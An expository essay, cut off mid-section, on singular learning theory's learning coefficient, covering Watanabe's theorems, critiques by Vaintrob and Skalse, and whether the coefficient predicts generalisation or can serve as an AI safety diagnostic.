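# Does a lower learning coefficient predict better generalisation, and can it serve as a safety diagnostic?

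## What the learning coefficient measures and what is claimed for it

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how complex a statistical model is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2001. Since 2020 a small group of researchers has applied the theory to neural networks. They hope λ will help explain why trained networks predict well on new data, and some also hope it will help make AI systems safe.

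Such a measure is needed because many neural networks have far more parameters than training examples and still predict well. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the network fits its examples. Classical statistics uses the number of parameters to judge a model's complexity, so a model with more parameters than examples should fit the accidents of its data and predict badly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes two results of Zhang and colleagues that make it harder to explain why large networks predict well. Large networks reach zero training error even when random noise replaces the labels in the data. A two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can also fit any labelling of n points with d coordinates each. For 50,000 small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

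A network fitted to noise has the same number of parameters as a network of the same design fitted to real labels, but only the second predicts new data, so the parameter count cannot explain the difference. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, still list why such oversized models predict well as an open problem.

### Regular and singular models

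A setting of a network's d parameters is a point w in d-dimensional parameter space, and the loss at w is the network's average error with those parameters. The training loss averages over the n training examples, while the population loss L(w) averages over the whole distribution they were drawn from. The learning coefficient λ describes the shape of the population loss around a minimum, which is a point w* with no lower loss nearby.

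Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means that moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a rate above zero. Near its minimum, the loss of a regular model curves upward in every direction. A model that fails either condition is singular.

A small singular model predicts a number from an input x using f(x) = w₁·w₂²·x. Only the product w₁w₂² affects the prediction, so the settings (1, 1), (4, ½) and (100, 1/10) all give f(x) = x. They lie on a curve of constant loss, and one of the two parameters is redundant. Neural networks have many such redundancies. In a network of ReLU units, which return positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the function.

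The mathematician Daniel Murfet called such generic symmetries boring in an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. The theory is mainly about degeneracies that differ from one solution to another. A degeneracy is a way of moving the parameters without changing the function. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, where the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any values.

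### How fast the volume shrinks

The definition of λ rests on counting solutions that are nearly as good as w*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, draw a ball around w*, small enough that no point in it has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of those points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Watanabe found the law by which this volume vanishes as ε goes to zero. Under some technical conditions, chiefly that the loss is an analytic function, it is

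V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ a positive rational number and m a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w*, and m is its multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is simply proportional to ε^λ. With the whole parameter space in place of the ball, and w* a global minimum, the same exponent is the learning coefficient of the model as a whole. Algebraic geometers know it as the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT. It equals the smallest local value among the best parameters.

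Lau and colleagues illustrate the exponent with two loss functions of two parameters. The first is w₁² + w₂², which has its minimum at the origin. The points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. This is an example of the regular case, in which the low-loss region for d parameters has a width proportional to √ε in each of d directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

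The other loss function is w₁²w₂⁴. Up to a constant factor, it is the population loss of the small model f(x) = w₁w₂²x when the right answer is always zero. The loss is zero on both axes, and the points with loss below ε form a cross around them. In the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, for a given w₂, w₁ can be as far from zero as √ε/w₂² or 1, whichever is smaller. Integrating over w₂ gives the cross an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The ε^(1/4) term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the cross has an area of 0.76, out of a total of 4 for the square.

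The exponent can also be interpreted as an amount of information. Saying which half of a region a point lies in takes one bit. Narrowing the low-loss region from tolerance ε to ε/2 takes −log₂[V(ε/2)/V(ε)] extra bits, which approaches λ for small ε. Lau and colleagues accordingly describe the LLC as the number of additional bits it takes to halve an already small error. That number is one bit in the bowl, half a million bits in a regular model with a million parameters, and a quarter of a bit in the cross, where halving the tolerance still leaves about 84% of the area. A low λ means "simple" in the sense that good solutions are plentiful near w* and finding one takes little information.

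Levine's example of multiplicity is the loss a²b². Its low-loss region has an area proportional to √ε · log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A single parameter with loss w² also has λ = 1/2, but m = 1. When a loss is a product of even powers, each variable raised to the power 2k contributes the candidate 1/(2k). λ is the smallest candidate, and m is the number of variables that attain it. In w₁²w₂⁴ the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 allows any analytic loss to be rewritten locally as such a product, but the rule then needs a correction for how the rewriting stretches volume. Nobody can do this by hand for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameters near the trained solution.

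The steepness of the loss has almost no effect on λ. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show that when the loss is a weighted sum of d′ squares, with d′ smaller than d, the weights affect only the constant c, and λ = d′/2. A loss with ten parameters that is a sum of eight squares therefore has λ = 4, however steep or shallow the eight directions are. Here 2λ is the number of effective parameters. For other losses 2λ need not be a whole number (it is ½ for w₁²w₂⁴), but Murfet and colleagues argue that it is still the only count with a geometric meaning.

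Second derivatives alone do not determine the learning coefficient λ. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have no curvature at the origin, but their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. Second derivatives do give a lower bound, since Muta and Imaizumi prove that the number of curved directions at a minimum is never more than 2λ.

A smooth, invertible change of variables also does not change λ, because it stretches volumes by a bounded factor, which cannot alter an exponent. But merely rescaling the weights does change common measures of sharpness, which describe how quickly the loss rises around a minimum.

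Two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different LLCs. In the small model f(x) = w₁w₂²x, the settings (0, 1) and (1, 0) both compute zero. When the true function is also zero, the loss behaves like w₁² near (0, 1), giving an LLC of 1/2, and like w₂⁴ near (1, 0), giving an LLC of 1/4. The LLC also depends on the data. If the true function is f(x) = x instead, every best setting has an LLC of 1/2. Murfet and colleagues report the same tendency in small networks, where a simpler true function gives a lower coefficient for the model as a whole.

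### From statistics to AI safety

Watanabe defined the global learning coefficient in a 2001 paper and set out the theory in a 2009 book. Neural networks were among the models he had in mind from the start, but few people outside his circle took up the subject. Susan Wei, Murfet and their colleagues in Melbourne presented the theory to deep-learning researchers in 2020. Later work with Lau and Furman added an explicit definition of the local coefficient and a way to estimate it in large networks.

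Murfet told Filan that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel prompted the connection with AI safety by asking him what the theory could contribute to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Murfet first answered that it was probably no use, but he had changed his mind by mid-2023. With Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others, he developed the developmental interpretability programme, which uses λ to detect the stages in which structure forms inside a network during training. Much of this work now comes from the research group Timaeus.

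### Senses of "generalisation"

Arguments about λ often go wrong because "generalisation" can mean several quantities. Machine-learning practitioners usually mean the test loss, which is the average error of one trained network on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. Sometimes they mean the generalisation gap, which is test loss minus training loss. The two measures rank networks in the same order when the networks have equal training loss, but otherwise the rankings may differ.

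Watanabe's theorems instead concern a Bayesian learner, which keeps every parameter setting, weights each by its prior plausibility and by how well it explains the data (these weights form the posterior), and averages their predictions. The Bayesian generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the truth and this averaged prediction. For n examples, it is close to λ/n when n is large. Murfet, in the same interview, called the averaged predictor "radically intractable" for real networks. The Gibbs error, which is the expected error of a single setting drawn at random from the posterior, is closer to what practitioners measure. But neither error is the test loss of a network trained by one run of gradient descent, the step-by-step method used in practice.

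People concerned with safety often use "generalisation" to mean out-of-distribution behaviour, which is how a network behaves on inputs unlike those used in training and testing. A held-out test set from the same source as the training data does not measure this.

### Three claims about λ

Three claims about λ are easy to run together:

- (a) Among solutions with equal training loss, the one with the lower λ has the lower test loss.
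- (b) λ tracks the test loss in the course of training.
- (c) λ carries information about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and so about safety.

The claim about equal training loss is the closest to the theorems. Murfet and colleagues offer an intuition for it. If one draws parameters at random around the best ones and raises the "temperature" of the draw, so that they scatter more widely, the total loss rises by about λ for each unit of temperature. When λ is small, the loss therefore rises little when the parameters are perturbed, and learning from a finite sample instead of the whole source perturbs them. Lau and colleagues also found experimental support when they trained an image classifier under different settings, most of which brought the training loss to zero. Higher test accuracy went with lower estimated LLC.

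Advocates also cite a similar but distinct principle, which Wang and Murfet (2026) state in *Patterning*: "among equal-loss solutions, the posterior favors those with lower LLC". This describes which solution a Bayesian learner selects. It takes a further argument to conclude that the selected solution has a lower test loss, and another to extend that conclusion to gradient descent. Lau and colleagues write that it is unknown whether the learning coefficient's connection with generalisation holds outside the Bayesian setting.

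It is unclear even whether λ should rise or fall as test loss improves during training. Murfet describes a learner that moves to a more complex but more accurate solution, so that λ rises as the loss falls. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition for a Bayesian learner, which switches to the more accurate solution once n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. If that solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 10, the switch happens at about n = 9,100 examples. λ can therefore rise while predictions improve within one run, even if a lower λ goes with better predictions among finished networks with equal training loss. The two patterns are compatible because the comparison between finished networks holds training loss constant, while a training run does not. A claim that λ "tracks" test loss therefore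 needs to specify the direction and the stage of training.

An experiment by Wang and Murfet shows why the claim about unfamiliar inputs needs separate evidence. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. They left out of the training data all strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore classify the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the two numbers were equal. Both rules also give the same accuracy on held-out strings from the same source, but they give different answers on the omitted strings. Of 100 networks trained on this data, most had learned the counting rule, and the average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.31.

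In this task, both rules also do equally well on the test set, so there is no difference in generalisation for the claim about equal training loss to predict. A difference in λ between them would affect which rule a Bayesian learner favours. That may not be the rule the designer wanted, and the theory's proponents are careful on this point. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, writes that inspecting the parameters of a singular model cannot show whether its learning follows the designer's intention. Levine treats it as an open question whether a small λ favours robust mechanisms at all. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that safety requires understanding the internal differences that equal performance can hide, and they use λ to reason about those differences. They do not present a low λ as a good sign, and in the case they work through,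 the solution with the lower λ is the misaligned one.

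## What the theorems prove about generalisation error

Watanabe proved two results that connect λ with learning from data. The first gives the total posterior weight of a model, or of a region of its parameter space, and the second gives the average error of a Bayesian learner's predictions. Both apply in the limit where the number of examples n grows while the model stays fixed.

### The free energy

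Suppose a learner has n examples X₁, …, Xₙ, drawn independently from a true distribution q. For each parameter setting w, the learner's model assigns a probability p(x|w) to an example x. The prior φ(w) is the plausibility assigned to w before seeing any data. The loss on an example is −log p(x|w), where log is the natural logarithm, and the training loss Lₙ(w) is the average loss over the n examples. Squared error and cross-entropy, the most common losses in deep learning, both have this form.

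After seeing the data, the learner weights each setting w in proportion to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)). The integral of this expression over all settings, Zₙ, is the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the data. The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ, so a lower free energy means a higher probability.

In a regular model with d parameters, the settings that fit n examples about as well as the best one lie within a distance of roughly 1/√n from it. They take up a share of the prior of about n^(−d/2), and the negative logarithm of that share is (d/2) log n. This is the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. Watanabe's theorem extends the formula to singular models. As Levine states it,

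Fₙ = n·Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where w₀ is a setting that reproduces the true distribution, λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity, and O(1) stands for a random remainder that does not grow with n. The coefficient λ has taken the place of d/2.

The volume law for λ explains the form of the penalty. A dataset of n examples can hardly distinguish two settings whose population losses differ by less than about 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into the law gives a volume of c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of this is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. The full proof is harder because the training loss fluctuates around the population loss. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) explains that the natural way to rescale these fluctuations gives 0/0 at the best settings. Hironaka's theorem supplies new coordinates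 in which the division is well defined.

### The λ/n law

The other theorem concerns Gₙ, the Bayesian generalisation error after n examples:

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + o(1/n)

where E is the average over possible training sets and o(1/n) is a remainder that becomes negligible beside 1/n. In terms of loss, the learner's expected loss on a new example is S + λ/n. S is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the lowest expected loss that any predictor can reach.

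The two theorems are connected because a Bayesian learner's expected loss on the next example equals the expected rise in free energy when that example arrives, E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ]. The free energy is therefore a running total of prediction losses, while the generalisation error concerns only the next example. If the free energy is about nS + λ log n, it rises by S + λ log((n + 1)/n), or roughly S + λ/n. Watanabe proved the λ/n law separately, since subtracting one approximation from another is not a proof.

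Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, checked the law on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one hidden layer. The true function was a matrix of rank 3, so a network needs at least three hidden units to represent it. He drew 25 training sets of 500 examples each and approximated the posterior by sampling. The table compares his results with the value the regular formula would give.

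| Hidden units | Parameters d | λ | d/(2n) | λ/n | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 13.5 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0284 |
| 4 | 48 | 15 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 60 | 16 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 72 | 17 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.0350 |

The measured errors are 3 to 5% above λ/n. For the largest network, the regular formula gives about twice the true error. Doubling the number of parameters from 36 to 72 raises λ by only 3.5.

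However, the law describes the average error over training sets. The error's standard deviation between training sets was 0.007 to 0.009, which is more than the difference in average error between the smallest and largest networks in the table. On a single training set, the network with the higher λ could easily have had the lower error.

Watanabe also tried networks with one and two hidden units, which cannot represent the true distribution. Their errors were 6.2 and 3.0, more than eighty times those in the table. Low complexity does not ensure low error when even a model's best parameters fit badly.

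The law has several conditions:

- Some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly (realisability). Hayashi and Sawada (2024), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, note that the theory extends to other cases if one measures error from the nearest distribution the model can express. The extension needs extra conditions.
- The loss is an analytic function of the parameters, and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded set.
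- The prior is well behaved near the best settings. Watanabe gives the example of a prior that vanishes like exp(−1/‖w‖²) at the only true setting, for which the error may not be proportional to 1/n at all.
- New examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

The choice of prior can change λ, even among allowed priors. Jeffreys' prior, a common default in statistics, is zero at singular points, and with it λ is at least d/2. The advantage of singular models in the table therefore depends on using a prior that is nonzero at their singular points.

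Statisticians use the law to compare designs. Hayashi and Sawada studied networks whose last hidden layer has to match concepts that people have labelled, such as a radiologist's findings in an X-ray. For three-layer linear networks, they proved that labelling only some of the concepts gives a smaller λ than labelling all of them, and therefore a smaller average Bayesian error. This is a sound use of λ, but it compares model classes rather than trained networks. A low λ also doesn't guarantee that the learned function is simple in any everyday sense, as the critic Joar Skalse has argued.

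### The Gibbs error and the singular fluctuation

The formula for the Gibbs error, the expected error of one parameter setting drawn at random from the posterior, contains another constant, the singular fluctuation ν. To estimate ν, one computes the variance across the posterior of the log-probability that the model gives each training example, adds up these variances and halves the sum. A large ν means that settings which fit the data about equally well still give different probabilities to individual examples.

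Watanabe's 2007 paper gives the leading terms of four expected errors, each relative to the true distribution:

| Predictor | Error on new data | Error on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | λ/n | (λ − 2ν)/n |
| One random posterior setting (Gibbs) | (λ + ν)/n | (λ − ν)/n |

In a regular model λ and ν both equal d/2, so the Gibbs error is d/n, twice the Bayesian error. In a singular model they generally differ, so λ alone cannot rank two models by Gibbs error. For example, if one model has λ = 10 and ν = 10 and another has λ = 12 and ν = 5, averaged predictions are better in the first, but a randomly drawn parameter setting does better in the second, because its λ + ν is 17 rather than 20.

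Subtracting the columns cancels λ and leaves a generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) of 2ν/n for both predictors. In the theory, λ sets the level of the Bayesian learner's test loss but does not affect the gap. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) compares the 2ν/n relation with simulations of several singular models, using the variance estimate of ν.

A statistician can also use the relation to estimate the Bayesian test loss without knowing λ or the true distribution, by adding an estimate of 2ν/n to the training loss. Watanabe built his widely applicable information criterion on this idea. In the linear network with six hidden units, the criterion's estimate averaged 0.0314, compared with a measured error of 0.0350.

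Ordinary training is further still from the Bayesian average, since it searches for a single setting that fits the data well. Murfet and colleagues quote Watanabe's result that the expected error of the single best-fitting setting is C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a random process over the true settings. C equals λ in a regular model but is generally larger in a singular one, where no theorem establishes that it rises and falls with λ.

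The formulas for other temperatures support the same conclusion. Multiplying the loss in the posterior weight by a number β changes the Gibbs error to (λ/β + ν)/n, where ν may depend on β. As β grows, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting settings and λ/β goes to zero, so near that limit λ can affect the error only through any relation it has to ν.

Murfet and colleagues tested how much the averaging matters in small networks. They trained each network by gradient descent, froze its early layers, and sampled the posterior over the last layer or the last two. Averaging over these layers alone improved predictions over the single trained network. A bell-curve approximation to the posterior, which would suit a regular model, gave errors at least ten times as large as those of the other methods. They also warn that in approximate Bayesian methods, the coefficient for the free energy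 can differ from the one for the prediction error, as earlier work had shown for networks with one hidden layer.

### How more data can favour the more complex solution

The free-energy formula also holds for part of the parameter space. Lau and colleagues restrict the integral to a small ball around a local minimum w* and obtain

Fₙ(region) ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) log n

where λ(w*) is the LLC. The posterior odds between two regions are the exponential of the difference between their free energies. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this formula to model how a learner comes to prefer one basin of the loss over another.

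The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, which is why a Bayesian learner eventually switches to the more accurate region. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B, but λ = 50 against 500. A's free energy minus B's is then

0.01·n − 450·log n

which is negative, in favour of A, until n/log n reaches 45,000. That happens near n = 600,000, where B takes over.

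| Examples n | Region with the lower free energy | Lead | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A | 4,045 | 0.0150 | 0.0500 |
| 100,000 | A | 4,181 | 0.0105 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000,000 | B | 3,783 | 0.01005 | 0.0005 |

A lead of 4,181 means odds of e^4181 to 1, so the learner puts practically all its weight on one region at a time. The change is also abrupt. Near n = 600,000, each further example multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.01, so roughly 1,000 examples shift the odds from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B. In a real sample the difference in training loss would fluctuate, so the crossing point would vary between datasets.

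The last two columns give the excess loss for a learner confined to each region, which is its expected loss on new data minus the lowest loss attainable in B. If the λ/n law holds within each region, the excess loss is 0.01 + 50/n for A and 500/n for B. B therefore predicts better from n = 45,000 onwards, but the full Bayesian learner favours A until about n = 600,000. At n = 100,000, A has about twice the excess loss of B.

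This happens because the free energy is a running total of prediction losses. B would have predicted badly while data were scarce, and those early losses remain in its total long after its predictions have become the better ones. Watanabe remarks in both the 2007 and the 2022 paper that the model with the lowest free energy is in general not the one with the lowest generalisation error.

With enough data, the learner favours the region with the lower loss, however complex that region is and whether or not its models behave as the designer wanted.

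### From the posterior to a training run

In the formula, n is the number of training examples, and there is no term for training time. The example therefore does not show that a network first finds the simple region A and later moves to B during training. If a network makes ten passes over 50,000 images, n is 50,000 throughout, and the posterior for those images does not change. n grows with training time only when every step uses new examples, and even then gradient descent does not sample from the posterior.

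Levine calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning and treats its extension to gradient descent as an open problem. As a reason for optimism, he mentions that Khan and Rue have derived stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from small batches of examples, as an approximation to a general Bayesian update rule. Their result relates stochastic gradient descent to Bayesian learning but does not show that the two select the same solutions.

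Levine proposes to study the question in deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of such networks exactly for certain starting weights. The function to be learned splits into separate components, each with a strength s. In a network with two matrices, the learned amount a of a component follows the equation τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a), where τ is a time constant. Each component stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to s, and stronger components rise first. The training loss therefore falls in steps, much as it would if the network were moving from simple to complex regions. In these networks, though, the growth rates fully explain the order of the steps without using posterior weights.

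The steps are hard to compare with λ because the LLC requires a local minimum, and between steps the network stays near a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The LLC fails there because the volume of nearby settings with a loss at or below that of the saddle does not shrink to zero. Levine asks for a suitable replacement, and for a proof or disproof of the claim that it rises each time the loss falls.

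### Finite data and many parameters

In the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob raises a separate objection that applies even to an ideal Bayesian learner. He accepts that Watanabe's formulas become accurate for any fixed network given enough examples, but argues that realistic networks may need far more examples than could be obtained. The theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while n grows, but large networks often have more parameters than examples. In the worst case, he writes, a guarantee needs a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

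His other point is that λ depends on exact degeneracy. Take the loss w₁² + δ·w₂² with δ = 0.000001. This is a regular model with λ = 1 for any positive δ, and λ falls to 1/2 only at δ = 0. But at a tolerance ε well above δ, w₂ can range almost freely, and the low-loss area grows like √ε, as it would with λ = 1/2. The tolerance that matters to a learner with n examples is about 1/n, so with 10,000 examples the learner behaves as if λ were 1/2. It behaves according to the true value, λ = 1, only with well over a million examples. A large network may have millions of nearly flat directions like w₂, and because the coefficients of separate directions add up, the gaps between their true and apparent values add up too.

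Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks the theory fails in practice:

- **Modular addition.** Small networks can learn to add numbers that wrap around at p, as hours do on a clock. An analysis that treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution predicted the free energy of such networks, and experiments confirmed it. The leading term is a numerical integral over that distribution. It does not come from any single basin, and it is not a rational number, as λ must be.
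- **Low-rank factorisation.** Here the learner approximates a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives an exact answer if some of the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its components) are zero and n is much larger than the inverse square of the smallest of the others. In trained networks the i-th singular value is roughly i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so no gap separates large values from negligible ones. With α = 0.4, the 1,000th and 1,001st differ by 0.04%. Vaintrob reports that setting the small values to zero and applying the theory gives a free energy that grows with the wrong power of n.

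Vaintrob only sketches the calculation for the factorisation case and says he leaves out much of the mathematics. He also concedes that worst-case estimates are weak evidence by themselves, since many complex systems approach their limits much sooner than theory can guarantee. Watanabe's linear networks did so at n = 500. But this result doesn't refute Vaintrob's argument, because those networks had at most 72 parameters and a true matrix of rank exactly 3, conditions that he says realistic networks lack.

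Vaintrob still regards the estimated LLC as a useful thermodynamic quantity, comparable to a heat capacity, that measures how the loss changes when the parameters are perturbed at a given scale. If he is right, a low estimated LLC can still accompany good predictions, but the λ/n law would not be the reason.

### A bound that does not need a Bayesian learner

Muta and Imaizumi recently proved the first link between the LLC and generalisation for networks trained in other ways. Their result is an upper bound. It builds on their theorem that, at a local minimum, the rank r of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss) is at most 2λ. The rank is the number of curved directions at the minimum.

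The proof uses coordinates in which the loss near the minimum is the sum of r squares and a remainder that is never negative and whose second derivatives are zero at the minimum. The squares alone would give λ = r/2. Adding the remainder cannot lower the loss, so it cannot enlarge the low-loss region or reduce λ. Hence λ is at least r/2.

Their other theorem concerns the covering number. Consider all the settings within a distance δ of a global minimum w₀, each of which assigns a loss to every possible example. The covering number at scale τ is the smallest number of reference functions such that each of these loss functions lies within τ of one of them. If a few references are enough, the neighbourhood contains few really different predictors, and chance has few opportunities to make a bad one look good on the training data. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the covering number is at most

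(1 + 2k/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

for every τ above a threshold ρ = Cδ². Here k limits how fast the loss changes along the curved directions, C is another constant, and λ is the LLC of w₀. Classical bounds of this kind have the number of parameters in the exponent.

Their Corollary 5 turns this into a statement about test loss. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/2b²), every setting w in the neighbourhood satisfies

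L(w) ≤ Lₙ(w) + 96·√(2λkb/n) + Cδ² + η

where L is the population loss, b is the largest loss on any example in the neighbourhood, and η is a margin that one can choose. The constant C may differ from the one in the threshold. Because the inequality covers all settings in the neighbourhood at once, it applies to whatever setting training ends at, provided that it lies there. The training method does not matter, so gradient descent qualifies.

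This is an advance on the Bayesian theorems, but it requires restrictive assumptions. Some parameter setting must achieve the lowest population loss that any function could reach, and the trained network must lie close to such a setting, not merely to a good local minimum. The loss must also be analytic, which rules out ReLU networks. In numerical checks of the rank theorem, Muta and Imaizumi found rough agreement for networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but no clear support with ReLU.

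The term Cδ² comes from the threshold on τ and does not shrink as n grows. A smaller neighbourhood reduces it, but then the trained network has to lie closer to w₀. The complexity term falls only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n in the Bayesian law, and its constant is large. With k = b = 1 and λ = 50, it stays at or above 1, the largest possible loss, until n exceeds 921,600, so the bound is uninformative for smaller n. Under the Bayesian law, the expected excess loss at that n is about 0.00005.

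The proof also relies on λ less than the result suggests. It establishes the bound with the rank r of the Hessian as the exponent, and only at the end replaces r with 2λ, which is known to be at least as large. The bound with r is never worse and sometimes tighter. In Muta and Imaizumi's example, a linear network with 26 parameters has to reproduce a rank-1 matrix as the product of a 10-by-2 and a 2-by-3 matrix. Two solutions both have λ = 7, but the Hessian has rank 12 at the one where both factors have rank 1, and rank 14 at the one where only the 2-by-3 factor does. The bound with r is therefore tighter at the first solution, even though λ is the same at both.

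An upper bound also cannot rank two networks. If one network's excess loss is at most 0.3 and another's is at most 0.5, the true values may be 0.2 and 0.1. The matrix example has another solution, in which only the 10-by-2 factor has rank 1 and λ = 10.5. With the same constants, its bound has a larger complexity term than the bound for a solution with λ = 7, but all of these solutions compute the same function, so their test losses are identical.

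## Models in which a complex function has the lower coefficient

Watanabe's theorems hold for any statistical model that meets their conditions, including models nobody would use to make predictions. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had earlier studied generalisation in neural networks, based an objection on this generality in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse accepts the theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalise.

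A learning machine has a rule that assigns a function to each parameter setting, which Skalse calls the parameter-function map. λ measures redundancy among the settings, so it can be connected to the simplicity of the functions only through this map. The designer chooses the map, and could choose one that gives the most complicated function the most redundancy, and so the lowest λ. A theorem that holds for every map therefore cannot show that solutions with low λ are simple.

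The λ/n law predicts low error when data are plentiful, but Skalse replies that this case was never puzzling. Classical learning theory already covers it using the VC dimension, the largest number of points a machine can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, a machine that fits its training data as well as it can needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of its best possible error with probability 1 − δ. The puzzle is why networks do well with far fewer examples. The answer must lie in their inductive bias, their tendency to pick some of the functions that fit the data over others.

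Skalse was responding to two popular introductions to the theory, Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023) and Liam Carroll's *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Hoogland equated complex singularities with fewer parameters, fewer parameters with simpler functions, and simpler functions with better generalisation.

### Skalse's polynomial

To break the link between low λ and simplicity, Skalse proposed a model with 15 parameters:

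f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Skalse supposed that the training data are the single point (1, 1). The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and the constant 1 looks like the most sensible guess. But he wrote that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged around x⁴ than around 1.

That is a mistake, as a short calculation shows. Let x⁴ be the true function, and let the inputs take at least five different values. The population loss then lies between two constant multiples of the summed squared errors in the five coefficients:

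(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂θ₃)² + (θ₄θ₅θ₆)² + (θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀)² + (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅)²

No two terms share a parameter, so λ is the sum of their learning coefficients. Each term contributes 1/2 by the rule for products of even powers, so λ = 5/2.

If the true function is instead the constant 1, the first term becomes θ₁² and the last becomes (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)². None of the last five parameters is zero at a solution, so changing any one of them changes their product at a nonzero rate, and the last term also contributes 1/2. The total is again 5/2, the same λ as an ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients.

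The two cases differ only in the multiplicity m. A squared product of k parameters near zero has multiplicity k. A sum of separate terms like this has multiplicity 1 plus the total of (k − 1) over the terms. A term whose product must equal 1 adds nothing to that total.

| True function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 |

The log log n term gives x⁴ an advantage, because its higher multiplicity lowers the free energy. Skalse seems to have reversed the formula after publishing it, since the product of five parameters is the coefficient of x⁴ in Murfet's first comment. In that version, the multiplicities are 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the constant has the advantage.

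Skalse's count of directions goes wrong because many of them cannot be combined. When θ₂ and θ₃ are both zero, either one can move without changing the function, but moving both changes it. Where such directions cross, the multiplicity m increases but the learning coefficient λ does not change. The set of optimal parameters has ten dimensions whether the true function is x⁴ or 1.

On the data point (1, 1), the loss depends only on f(1), the sum of the five coefficients. Raising θ₁ always changes that sum at the same rate, so every solution has one curved direction and the same values, λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

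The model is still biased towards x⁴, as Skalse wanted to show. If each parameter is drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, the product of the last five is within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.317 and within 0.1 of one with probability 0.019. For θ₁ both probabilities are 0.05. A random setting is therefore about 17 times as likely to have all its coefficients within 0.1 of those of x⁴ as of those of the constant. λ does not measure this bias, which comes from the prior and the map from parameters to functions.

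### A model in which λ does favour the complex function

A smaller model gives the reversal that Skalse was after:

f(x) = a + (1 − b²)x⁴

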